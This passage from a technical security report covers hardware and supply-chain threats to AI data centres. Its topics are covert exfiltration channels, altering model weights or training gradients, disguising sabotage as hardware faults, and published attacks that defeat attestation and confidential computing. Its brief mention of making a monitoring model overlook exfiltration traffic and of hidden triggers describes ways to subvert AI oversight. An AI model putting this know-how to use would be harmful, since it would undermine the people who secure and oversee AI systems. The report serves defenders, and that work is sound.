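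Sound can carry data over a few metres. Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, sent ultrasound from computer speakers to a smartwatch that the attacker had already infected, achieving up to 50 bit/s at more than 6 metres. The laptop results at 50 bit/s were uneven, with 12.5% of bits wrong at 6 metres, all wrong at 8 and none wrong at 9. The error rates rise in steps of about 4.2%, or one bit in 24, which suggests that each test used a very short message. At 5 bit/s, the laptop's signal arrived without errors at every distance tested. Servers rarely have speakers, and most secure sites could ban smartwatches.

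Optical channels suit a data centre better, because network switches have rows of status lights and often stand in view of a security camera. In *xLED*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) controlled these lights with malicious code on the switch. They sent between 10 and just over 1,000 bit/s per light, though the higher speeds required a light sensor instead of an ordinary camera. Several lights together could send more. The receiver needs a clear view, so a solid cabinet door or tape over the lights would block the signal.

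A metal enclosure blocks radio but not low-frequency magnetic fields, which can carry stolen data out. *ODINI* (2018) calculated a theoretical limit of 30 to 300 bit/s for desktop computers and a server at distances up to 1.5 metres, and noted that real rates are usually lower. *MAGNETO* (2018), which used a smartphone as the receiver, achieved 5 bit/s without errors only within 3 centimetres, and concluded that the method suits only small secrets such as keys and passwords.

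Power-based channels vary widely in speed. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists 10 or 1,000 bit/s for PowerHammer, which changes a computer's power use so that a sensor on the electrical wiring can read the signal. In *SPECTER*'s own method, malware switches USB devices on and off. A phone charging from the computer received 0.2 to 0.25 bit/s, and someone watching a USB mouse could read 1 bit/s. The malware needs administrator rights, and the switching may produce notifications or visibly interrupt the device.

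| Channel | Best reported speed | Range or receiver | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory radio, BitJabber | 300,000 bit/s | Within 3 m | Under 1 millisecond | 10 months |
| Video cable, Sun and colleagues | 21,600 bit/s | Up to 87.5 m at lower speeds | 12 milliseconds | 12 years |
| Memory radio, *RAMBO* | 1,000 bit/s | 3 m | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
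| Switch lights, Guri and colleagues | Just over 1,000 bit/s | Line of sight | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Power line, PowerHammer | 1,000 bit/s | Sensor on the wiring | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Ultrasound, Guri | 50 bit/s | About 6 m | 5 seconds | 5,000 years |
| Magnetic field, *MAGNETO* | 5 bit/s | 3 cm | 51 seconds | 50,000 years |
| USB power, Choi and colleagues | 1 bit/s | In view of the device | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |

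The speeds come from different laboratories, and published figures for the same channel don't always agree. Guri and colleagues give 4,800 bit/s for USBee, which uses a USB connection as a radio transmitter, while Choi and colleagues give 160 to 640 bit/s. Most of the tests used desktop computers or laptops in quiet conditions. A data hall has thousands of machines that emit heat, noise and radio signals, and nobody in these studies measured how well a channel works there.

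Spies have exploited accidental emissions. RAND recounts a case in which the CIA analysed the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. ESET's 2021 survey found no confirmed case of malware deliberately producing such emissions. An attacker close enough to place a receiver could often use a simpler method, such as bribing the person who works at the machine.

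### Altering a model

An attacker can easily damage a model at random, but this is rarely useful. To make the model give a chosen answer to a chosen question, or to hide a trigger in it, an attacker usually needs a copy of the weights to experiment on, and so often steals them first. An attacker with enough access could instead run a short extra round of training inside the cluster.

The effect of altering a model depends on which copy the attacker changes. Eclypsium's DPU demonstration changed only the copy in a running machine. A change to the saved file lasts longer and spreads to every server that loads the file, but the attacker needs write access to storage to make it. The operator can detect the change by comparing the file with a fingerprint taken when the training software saved it, as long as the attacker can't change the fingerprint too.

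Altering a model during training is harder. The weights change at every step, so later training may reduce or erase a single edit. An attacker could instead push the gradients slightly in the same direction over many steps. Every later checkpoint would then contain the change, and the fingerprints would all match because the training software saved the altered weights. But the malicious firmware would have to find the right numbers among trillions of calculations.

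Poisoning the training data could produce a similar result without any tampered hardware. Guo and Tomlinson treat this as a separate supply-chain threat because developers rely on outside datasets and ready-made models. They report a significant increase in incidents involving malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

Altering a model can also help an attacker steal weights. RAND gives the example of a company that uses a model to spot malicious network traffic. An attacker who made that model overlook certain traffic could then send the weights out without the model flagging them.

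### Sabotage that looks like a broken part

In 2024 Meta reported that the training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, stopped unexpectedly 419 times over a 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required substantial work by staff.

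If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about 47 times a day, or about once every half hour. Better hardware and software may have lowered the rate since 2024, but this estimate fits the daily and sometimes hourly failures that Guo and Tomlinson describe.

A saboteur could hide among so many faults, but only by doing little damage. One extra stop a day on Meta's cluster would have raised the daily average from 7.8 to 8.8, which engineers could easily take for bad luck. If each extra stop wasted half an hour, the run would lose about 2% of its time. Delaying a rival by months would take many more failures or much longer ones, which someone would investigate.

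Slowing the network might do more harm for the same risk. The machines in a large training run usually wait for one another at each step, so a network card that delays its traffic can hold back thousands of GPUs without causing a crash. Engineers look for slow machines and would probably replace the card, but they would have no particular reason to suspect its firmware.

An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could simply use BMCs to switch off every server at once, but the run could resume from its last checkpoint. Destroying the checkpoints and their backups would be worse, because the company could lose weeks of work. To do that, the attacker would need control of the storage zone as well as the training servers.

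An attacker could disguise subtler sabotage as silent data corruption, which occurs when a processor or GPU gives a wrong result without reporting an error. When a GPU produces a strange number, a defective chip is the natural explanation and almost always the right one. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests and later corrupt data this way. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, but that figure covers only the cases it noticed.

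Constant repairs also help the attacker. A technician replaces the suspect part, the errors stop, and the old part goes back to the manufacturer along with any evidence in its firmware. Failures that cluster around one supplier or firmware version would be more suspicious than scattered ones, but a bad production batch could cause the same pattern. To tell sabotage from a defect, the operator would need to keep some failed parts and examine them.

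### What checkpoints and repeated calculations reveal

Checkpoints are more useful for limiting the damage than for finding its cause. If a model starts to behave oddly, engineers can resume training from an earlier checkpoint, but only if they notice the problem while they still have a clean one. Comparing checkpoints can show when the weights began to change in an unusual way, but a small, deliberate change may be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

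Repeating a calculation is a stronger test. Engineers load a checkpoint on a different machine, run it on the same data and compare the results. The software has to add numbers in a fixed order, because otherwise rounding differences make the results disagree even when both machines work correctly. If the results still differ, at least one machine is faulty or compromised. If the error appears only on certain inputs and a known-good chip doesn't reproduce it, tampering becomes more likely, although some ordinary defects also depend on the input.

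Repeating every calculation would double the cost of training, so an operator would probably check a sample. If the operator repeats a random 1% of the calculations, the chance of catching an attacker who has altered *k* of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. This is 1% for a single altered calculation, 63% for a hundred and 99% for about 460. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect the sustained changes to gradients described above than one well-chosen change.

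The test can miss malicious firmware if both machines run the same copy, because they can give the same wrong answer. The second machine should therefore preferably have different hardware or firmware. Malicious firmware might also behave correctly whenever it detects a test. The operator can make detection harder by choosing the sample after the original work has run and running the repeat as an ordinary job.

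Training clusters already have some of the software for such checks. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique called dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines repeat only the part of a step that a failed machine lost. This lets training recover quickly without going back to a checkpoint, but an operator could use the same method to compare machines that haven't failed. Google already uses software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to guard against silent data corruption, and these would catch some sabotage as well.

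### No public case, and two explanations

There is no publicly known case of someone stealing a leading AI model's weights, or sabotaging a training run, through tampered hardware or firmware. Leading models have leaked in other ways, and RAND counted at least one irreversible leak by 2024, arguably two. Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral both leaked through people who had been given access to them. LLaMA spread online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and in January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked the company's model.

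One explanation for the lack of hardware cases is that attackers have easier routes. RAND's study lists 38 ways to get at model weights, and many involve ordinary failings such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and forgotten copies. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, through an access link with overly broad permissions. A leak of that size at an AI company could include the entire one-terabyte model, without anyone tampering with a chip.

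Insiders are another easier route. Participants in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence methods, such as recruiting staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The study was about research know-how, which people can carry in their heads, so the rating doesn't fully apply to weights. But RAND's interviewees agreed that insiders are a serious risk to weights as well. Guo and Tomlinson extend the concern to AI agents, which can have an employee's access and act without close supervision.

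Attackers may not need to enter the cluster, because they can query a model many times through its public service and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson refer to cases that Anthropic has reported. A state that wants the full model may still prefer theft, but being able to imitate it reduces the number of attackers who would pay for a hardware operation.

The other explanation is that such attacks happen and almost nobody detects them. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check these accounts because the experts can't publish their evidence. Cost is also less of an obstacle for a state that already has a firmware implant and people who can intercept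 deliveries, since using them again adds little expense.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists and leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. The ranking reflects how much harm they think such an attack would do, but it is little evidence of how often such attacks happen. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

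The two explanations apply to different attackers. Criminals who stole weights or stopped a training run would probably demand a ransom or offer the model for sale, and the victim would struggle to keep that quiet. The lack of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals rarely attack AI companies through hardware. It is weak evidence about states, because a state would have every reason to keep a theft secret, and a company might mistake sabotage of its training run for faulty parts. However, states too can often use a stolen password or a recruited employee instead of a hardware attack.

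## How hardware proves its integrity and where the proof fails

Modern hardware can produce an attestation, a signed record of the firmware and software it has loaded. Operators can use these records to check thousands of servers without reading their firmware by hand, and can refuse to decrypt a model's weights on any machine whose record is wrong. Attestation works well against altered startup firmware, but it depends on secrets and protections inside the processor. Since 2025, researchers have defeated these with equipment that costs less than a cheap laptop.

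### From a key in silicon to the weights

Five steps lead from the chip factory to the decision to release the weights.

1. The chip maker builds the root of trust, including a secret signing key, into the silicon.
2. During startup, secure boot refuses to run any program without a valid signature.
3. With measured boot, each program calculates the hash of the next one before starting it and adds the result to a register in a security chip. Measured boot only keeps a record and doesn't stop anything from running.
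4. For attestation, the security chip signs the register's value. It includes a random number that the verifier has just sent, so an attacker can't reuse an old record.
5. The verifier, a separate machine, checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Suppose someone altered a server's UEFI firmware during shipping, and the server now requests the key to a set of weights. This example uses numbers from 0 to 999 because real hashes are usually 256 bits or longer. To record a program's hash, the register multiplies its current value by seven, adds the hash and keeps the last three digits.

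| Program | Hash on a clean server | Register | Hash on the altered server | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before startup | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| UEFI firmware | 412 | 412 | 731 | 731 |
| Boot loader | 205 | 089 | 205 | 322 |
| Kernel | 873 | 496 | 873 | 127 |

The verifier expects 496 and receives 127, so it doesn't send the key. The altered firmware can't remove its own entry, because the root of trust recorded it before the firmware ran and the register has no command for restoring an earlier value. The firmware could still report false hashes for the programs that load later. With these small numbers, reporting 972 instead of 205 for the boot loader would bring the register back to 089, and the final value would match. With a real hash function, such a number is practically impossible to find.

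Secure boot would have stopped this server earlier if the altered firmware had no valid signature. Measured boot also exposes unexpected firmware that is validly signed, such as an old version with a known flaw that an attacker has reinstalled.

The comparison depends on the verifier's list of expected values. Every legitimate firmware update changes these values, and so can replacement boards, which a cluster with daily repairs receives in large numbers. If the list is out of date, healthy servers can't get their keys, and staff may get used to overriding the alarm. An attacker who can edit the list can add the altered firmware's values to it. The record also covers only startup, so it doesn't change if someone breaks into the server later.

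### Checking the parts inside the server

A server's startup record often leaves out the small computers in its network cards, drives and GPUs. When Eclypsium changed a model's weights through a data processing unit (DPU), a record of only the host's firmware would not have revealed the attack.

A platform certificate is a list of a server's parts and serial numbers that the manufacturer signs at the factory. When the server arrives, the buyer's software reads the serial numbers of the parts inside and compares them with the list. If someone has swapped the network card, its number won't match. But an original card with altered firmware still reports the right number, and a counterfeit can copy that number. A device that doesn't identify itself, such as a passive tap on a connection, won't appear in the comparison.

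SPDM, the protocol that de Freitas and colleagues used to check USB devices and internal cards, can detect the copied number. As in USB authentication, the card proves its identity by signing a random number from the host. The host can then request signed hashes of the card's firmware and set up an encrypted connection.

A counterfeit without a valid key fails the first check. A genuine card with altered firmware fails the second, provided the card has its own root of trust. If the card's ordinary firmware calculates the hashes, an attacker who alters that firmware can make it report the expected hashes. The operator also has to refuse cards that can't take part in the check.

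AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and network cards. OpenTitan is another open design. Outsiders can search the published designs for mistakes and hidden functions, but they can't tell from a design whether the factory built the same circuit.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
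| Secure boot | Firmware without a valid signature | Old signed firmware with a known flaw, unless the maker has blocked it; anything signed with a stolen key |
| Measured boot with attestation | Any measured firmware that isn't on the verifier's list | Later break-ins; parts that nothing measures |
| Platform certificate | Parts that someone swapped or removed after the factory | Altered firmware in an original part; hidden additions |
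| SPDM | Counterfeit parts; altered firmware, if the part's root of trust is sound | Genuine parts with malicious circuits |
| Open root of trust | Design flaws that reviewers can find | A factory that changes the design |

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key approved a particular file, but it isn't evidence that the chip running the file is free of tampering. A chip with a hardware Trojan can load the correct firmware, hash it correctly and sign an accurate record, because the Trojan doesn't change the firmware. A Trojan in the root of trust could also sign false records.

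Someone who steals a vendor's signing key can sign altered firmware that passes secure boot on every product that trusts the key. Measured boot still produces a different hash, but a verifier will detect the change only if it checks the hash against its own list of approved versions, rather than accepting anything the vendor has signed. Replacing the stolen key can be slow, because some chips store the matching public key, or a hash of it, permanently in fuses, and the maker can change it only if it left room for a spare.

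The signature check itself can also have a bug. Supermicro's management controllers accepted altered firmware although nobody had stolen a key.

### Hermes and the reason to encrypt the GPU's connection

Attestation helps the verifier decide whether to release the weights, but the server then has to decrypt them. *Hermes Attack* (2021), by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, shows that an eavesdropper can then copy a model by recording traffic on the PCIe connection between a computer and its GPU. The computer sends both the weights and the GPU's instructions over this connection, in a format that Nvidia had not published. The researchers worked out the format and used the recordings to rebuild each model's structure and weights, producing copies as accurate as the originals.

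The researchers tested consumer graphics cards and image-recognition models, which are far smaller than leading language models. A larger model would produce far more traffic, but it would still have to cross the connection unless it was already on the GPU. The IOMMU can't stop a device that only listens to the traffic, so the obvious defense is encryption.

### What confidential computing protects on a GPU

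Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts that connection and works with a similar protection in the server's main processor, which runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys it withholds from the host's operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines.

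| Where the weights are | Protection |
|---|---|
| Server main memory | The processor encrypts it |
| PCIe connection to the GPU | The confidential virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the traffic |
| GPU memory | The GPU blocks access from the host; on the H100 it doesn't encrypt the contents |
| NVLink between GPUs | Encrypted on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation |
| Network between servers | Needs separate encryption |

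*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor and GPU prove their integrity. The processor signs a record of the virtual machine's software, and the GPU signs its own report. The GPU releases the session keys only after both have passed verification.

According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treats the links between them as private. On the Blackwell B300, customers can have one, two, four or eight GPUs each while sharing the switches that connect them, which the host still manages. A customer can verify the processor, the GPU's mode and some signs that the links are healthy, but can't yet get a signed record of the switch-management software or the routes it has set.

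The protection can slow work down, which is a reason to leave it off. *The Serialized Bridge* cites earlier tests on Hopper in which heavy computation ran at close to normal speed, while work that moved a lot of data between processor and GPU slowed down. The paper's own tests cover only one server, and it leaves InfiniBand and remote DMA to future work. Training a large model depends on those connections, so the results apply more directly to running a finished model than to training one.

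Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's confidential computing to isolate memory and verify code, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 task force, points out. An attacker who defeats the processor may therefore not need to attack the GPU.

### Why the protection stops at physical attack

Chip makers designed confidential computing for a customer who rents a server and fears that someone has taken over its software. The chip makers expect the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. Researchers often make similar assumptions. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large AI models, assumes the H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks that physically swap the GPU or place a device on the memory connection.

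This limit exists partly because resisting someone who can touch the memory takes extra storage and time at every access. The processor has to detect changed data and tell current data from old. Intel's SGX for desktop computers had such protections but could encrypt only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version dropped these protections so that it could encrypt one terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel has discontinued the desktop version, partly because of its performance.

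Current server processors retain only deterministic memory encryption. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who can watch the memory can't read it directly, but can see when a value repeats and gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings.

### Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), researchers used one to record which addresses a protected program accessed. Such equipment was thought to cost about $170,000, so the attack seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. Four attacks published since 2025 have shown that attackers don't need that much funding.

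| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Systems affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Physical access to the memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Reads and changes protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Second-hand electronics | Physical access to the memory | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Steals the attestation key in 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Steals keys and forges attestation |
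| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Takes over TDX virtual machines and forges their attestation |

Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost at under 50 euros. BadRAM, which began this line of research in late 2024, broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reported.

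The WireTap attack reads memory traffic without altering it. Its developers, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, slowed the memory down so that inexpensive instruments could record the traffic, then recovered the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. The attack took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Much of the same team extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues built the interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. They recorded the encrypted memory while Intel's attestation software was signing, and recovered the key from a single signing operation. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that the whole attack takes three minutes, though an attacker must also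 have compromised the operating system's kernel.

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false record for any computer. They also presented another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU programs without any protection while passing both checks. This is the most important result for AI companies, because it defeated Nvidia's confidential mode without tampering with the GPU. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine but did not forge the attestation.

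TEE.fail still needed bulky instruments beside the server. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a compact board that runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. When the processor writes new data, the board can make the memory module discard it and suppress the error signal. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited.

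Intel and AMD responded to each attack in much the same way. Intel called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and declined to issue official vulnerability numbers. It recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that this later attack works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6, but did not change its policy. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

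These replies are consistent with what the companies had published before the attacks, but they don't help a customer who bought the feature to protect against physical tampering. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust new hardware as unrealistic as of 2026.

### Forging the record without opening the server

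Three attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, and all three target AMD processors. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed the first, Fabricked, in April. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that AMD's processors rely on the server's UEFI firmware to set up the routes by which data reaches memory, and then to lock them. Malicious firmware can leave the routes unlocked and divert the messages that the processor's security chip sends to set up its table of protected memory. The table is never set up, but the processor still reports success.

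The host can then read the customer's memory or forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests on Zen 5 processors. Unlike the interposer attacks, it falls within AMD's threat model, which treats the UEFI as untrusted. AMD gave the flaw a vulnerability number and listed firmware updates for older generations too.

In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the project that also published Fabricked, showed another way for a malicious host to read and change protected memory or forge reports. The attack redirects the security chip's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device that imitates memory, so the startup checks succeed.

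*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses flaws in the security chip to extract the seed from which the processor derives the keys it uses to sign attestations. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version so that a customer can tell whether a machine is up to date. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for any version and pass off an outdated machine as a patched one.

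Fabricked is the most relevant of the three to supply-chain attacks because it requires control of the UEFI firmware, which an implant in the boot chip gives an attacker. An operator who also uses measured boot on the host could detect the altered firmware before starting any confidential virtual machine. A customer who rents the server typically sees only the virtual machine's record, so they still have to trust the operator to check the host.

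### Intercepted servers and shared buildings

Someone who intercepts a server in transit has everything TEE.fail requires, because they can open the case, start their own operating system and work undisturbed for hours. They could extract the attestation key, remove the interposer and reseal the box. The buyer would receive a server with no added parts and unaltered firmware, and it would pass all the checks in the earlier table.

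The attacker could later use the stolen key on another computer to sign a false record in that server's name. If the verifier accepts the record, the attacker receives the key that decrypts the weights. They would still need a way to reach the verifier and a copy of the encrypted weights. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack, but researchers have demonstrated the key theft and the forgery it depends on.

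In a shared building, a contractor or another tenant would more likely leave an interposer in place. They need a few minutes with the server switched off, which a repair visit provides. They also need control of the server's software, which a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) might provide. DDRop doesn't slow the memory, so the operator can't rely on reduced speed as a warning, but a technician who opens the server and knows what to look for can see the extra board.

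Attestation also does little to show where a computer is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's version relies on an identity fused into the GPU and on Nvidia's keys, neither of which reveals the GPU's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary encrypted connections. A customer can verify a genuine server while unknowingly connected to a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

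One remedy is to accept only known machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers list individual processors they know to be in secure locations, or verify the location itself. *TEE Anchor* proposes supplementing the chip maker's attestation with an endorsement from the organisation running the machine. Intel says owners can use platform certificates to identify the machines they control.

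An AI company with its own servers could keep such a list fairly easily. The list would block a forged record made with a key from someone else's processor, but not one made with a key stolen from the company's own server before delivery, since that processor is on the list. Accepting key requests only over the cluster's internal network adds some protection, because an attacker must first gain access to that network.

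Confidential computing is still useful despite these weaknesses. An intruder who controls the host's software needs a flaw in the processor or somebody in the building to get the weights, which they could otherwise read directly from main memory. It adds strong protection when used with locked doors and inspected deliveries, but it is a poor substitute for them.

### Accelerators that don't trust the host

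Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect themselves even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Each accelerator would have its own root of trust and control which memory the host can access. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt them internally and encrypt them again before anything left the chip. It would also run only authorised code and encrypt its links to other accelerators. An attack like TEE.fail would expose much less, because the main processor would never hold the weights or their keys.

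Even if each program is approved separately, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to leak the weights, and current accelerators have no mechanism to stop this. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the main processor and attests both the tasks and their sequence. Another approach merges many operations into a few large programs and verifies beforehand that they can't leak data, alone or in combination. It doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but it may make the software harder to write.

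Only chip makers can add the hardware features, which take years to develop. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it urges them to demand these features while vendors are still designing the chips.

### Tamper response and devices that hold weights

Even an accelerator that excludes the host has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and their memory. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an attempt to open it and erases its keys. Banks use such devices to store keys, but an AI server is harder to enclose because it needs large amounts of power, cooling and data. Technicians also open servers often, and each repair would erase the keys. Staff would then have to inspect the machine and attest it again before reloading them.

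Tamper-evident hardware leaves a trace of an intrusion that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal, but doesn't prevent the intrusion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues by analogy with nuclear inspections that tamper evidence is the right standard for chips that verify international AI agreements. It is less suitable for protecting secret weights, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can start an investigation but can't recover a stolen model.

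Ansari also describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for a "guarantee processor", which would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor every instruction and data transfer. They recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan for its root of trust. It is meant to enforce limits on computing, but a similar design could block the export of weights. One protected processor is easier to seal than thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, though it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through it would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip limits of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips.

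A device built specifically to hold weights would go further. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth among their top priorities and confidential computing fourth. Such a module would work best if it both stored and ran the model, because it could then accept prompts and return answers without having any command to export the weights. A module that only stored the weights would have to send them to an ordinary GPU, where they would be exposed to the existing risks again.

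Running a large model takes many accelerators, so the module might have to be a whole sealed rack. It would suit running a finished model better than training one, because during training the weights change constantly and pass between thousands of machines. The buyer would also know less about the module's contents than about an ordinary server's, because the seal against attackers would keep out the buyer's inspectors too.

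## Securing an AI data centre through purchasing, inspection, media rules and standards

Attestation can't rule out that somebody opened a server on its way to the buyer, and accelerators that are fully protected from a hostile host are still years away. An operator therefore depends on ordinary controls over how it buys, receives, repairs and discards its machines. Most of these controls are well understood, but they are hard to apply to tens of thousands of servers when technicians open some of them every day.

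### Choosing suppliers and shipping the server

WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers of US data centres, advises buyers to find out where companies design, assemble, program, update and service critical equipment, and who ultimately owns each vendor. Knowing the country of assembly isn't enough, because a network card assembled in Mexico may still get its firmware updates from a company in China.

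WilmerHale recommends contracts that require a bill of materials, authenticated updates, and prompt notice of vulnerabilities and incidents. The buyer should also keep the right to audit and test the equipment, substitute another product and end the contract. Thiergart and colleagues want suppliers to pass their security terms down to subcontractors, and buyers to check companies four or five steps up the supply chain.

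These terms give the buyer information and a legal claim, but they don't detect a board that has been tampered with. They are also hard to obtain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that few companies make the key AI hardware, so buyers have little bargaining power. A company competing for scarce GPUs can't easily demand that the maker open its firmware to auditors.

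For shipping, the factory can fit numbered seals, photograph them and send the record separately from the goods. The receiving staff have to compare the seals with the photographs, because the NSA's workshop opened and resealed boxes, and a seal that looks intact is weak evidence that nobody opened the box. The carrier can track the lorry and report every unplanned stop. Cisco has used delivery addresses with no visible link to the customer, which makes it harder for an interceptor to know which parcel to open. Such addresses are difficult to arrange for a delivery that fills several lorries.

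### Inspection on arrival

Thiergart and colleagues call for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards. The table also includes simpler checks and gives the main limits of each method, which follow from how the attacks work.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and serial numbers | Opened crates and swapped parts | Careful resealing and copied numbers |
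| X-ray comparison with a reference board | Added chips, wires and interposers | Altered firmware and most Trojans inside a chip |
| Electrical tests | Unexpected connections or power use | Dormant circuits |
| Firmware comparison | Changed code in any chip that inspectors can read | Chips with no command to read the code back |
| Trial run on an isolated network | Unexpected traffic | Implants that wait for months |

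X-ray inspection can miss tampering, as when Hezbollah's airport scanners missed the explosive in its pagers. It is most useful when inspectors can compare the result with an image of an untampered board. For comparison, an operator can ask the manufacturer for design files or buy a reference board through another supply channel. Neither helps if the manufacturer altered the design or every board.

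Inspectors comparing firmware should read the memory chip with their own equipment, because an implant such as iLOBleed can fake the version that the baseboard management controller (BMC) reports.

### What a sample of 100 servers can find

Thorough inspection is slow, so operators usually inspect a sample. Suppose an attacker has altered 1 server in 1,000. Each randomly chosen server has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered server among 100 is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%.

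| Servers inspected | Chance of finding an altered one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

These figures assume a large delivery and inspectors who never miss an altered server. If inspectors miss half of the altered servers they examine, the chance of finding one in 100 inspections falls to about 5%. If a thorough inspection takes four hours, 2,995 of them would occupy six people for a year.

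An attacker who alters a single machine is even harder to catch. Inspecting 100 machines in a delivery of 10,000 gives a 1% chance of finding the altered one, and a 95% chance requires inspecting 9,500.

Sampling is more likely to catch an attacker who tampers with repeated deliveries. If the buyer inspects 100 servers from each of ten deliveries, the chance of at least one discovery rises to 63%. One discovery could also prompt the buyer to search everything, so an attacker with a valuable operation to protect may find even a 10% chance of discovery too risky. The operator can raise that chance by running quick checks, such as firmware comparison, on every machine and by fully inspecting the few servers that control the rest of the cluster.

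### Apple's checks for Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives an unusually detailed public account of how the company checks its AI servers. These servers use chips that Apple designs, and they handle requests too demanding for a user's phone or computer.

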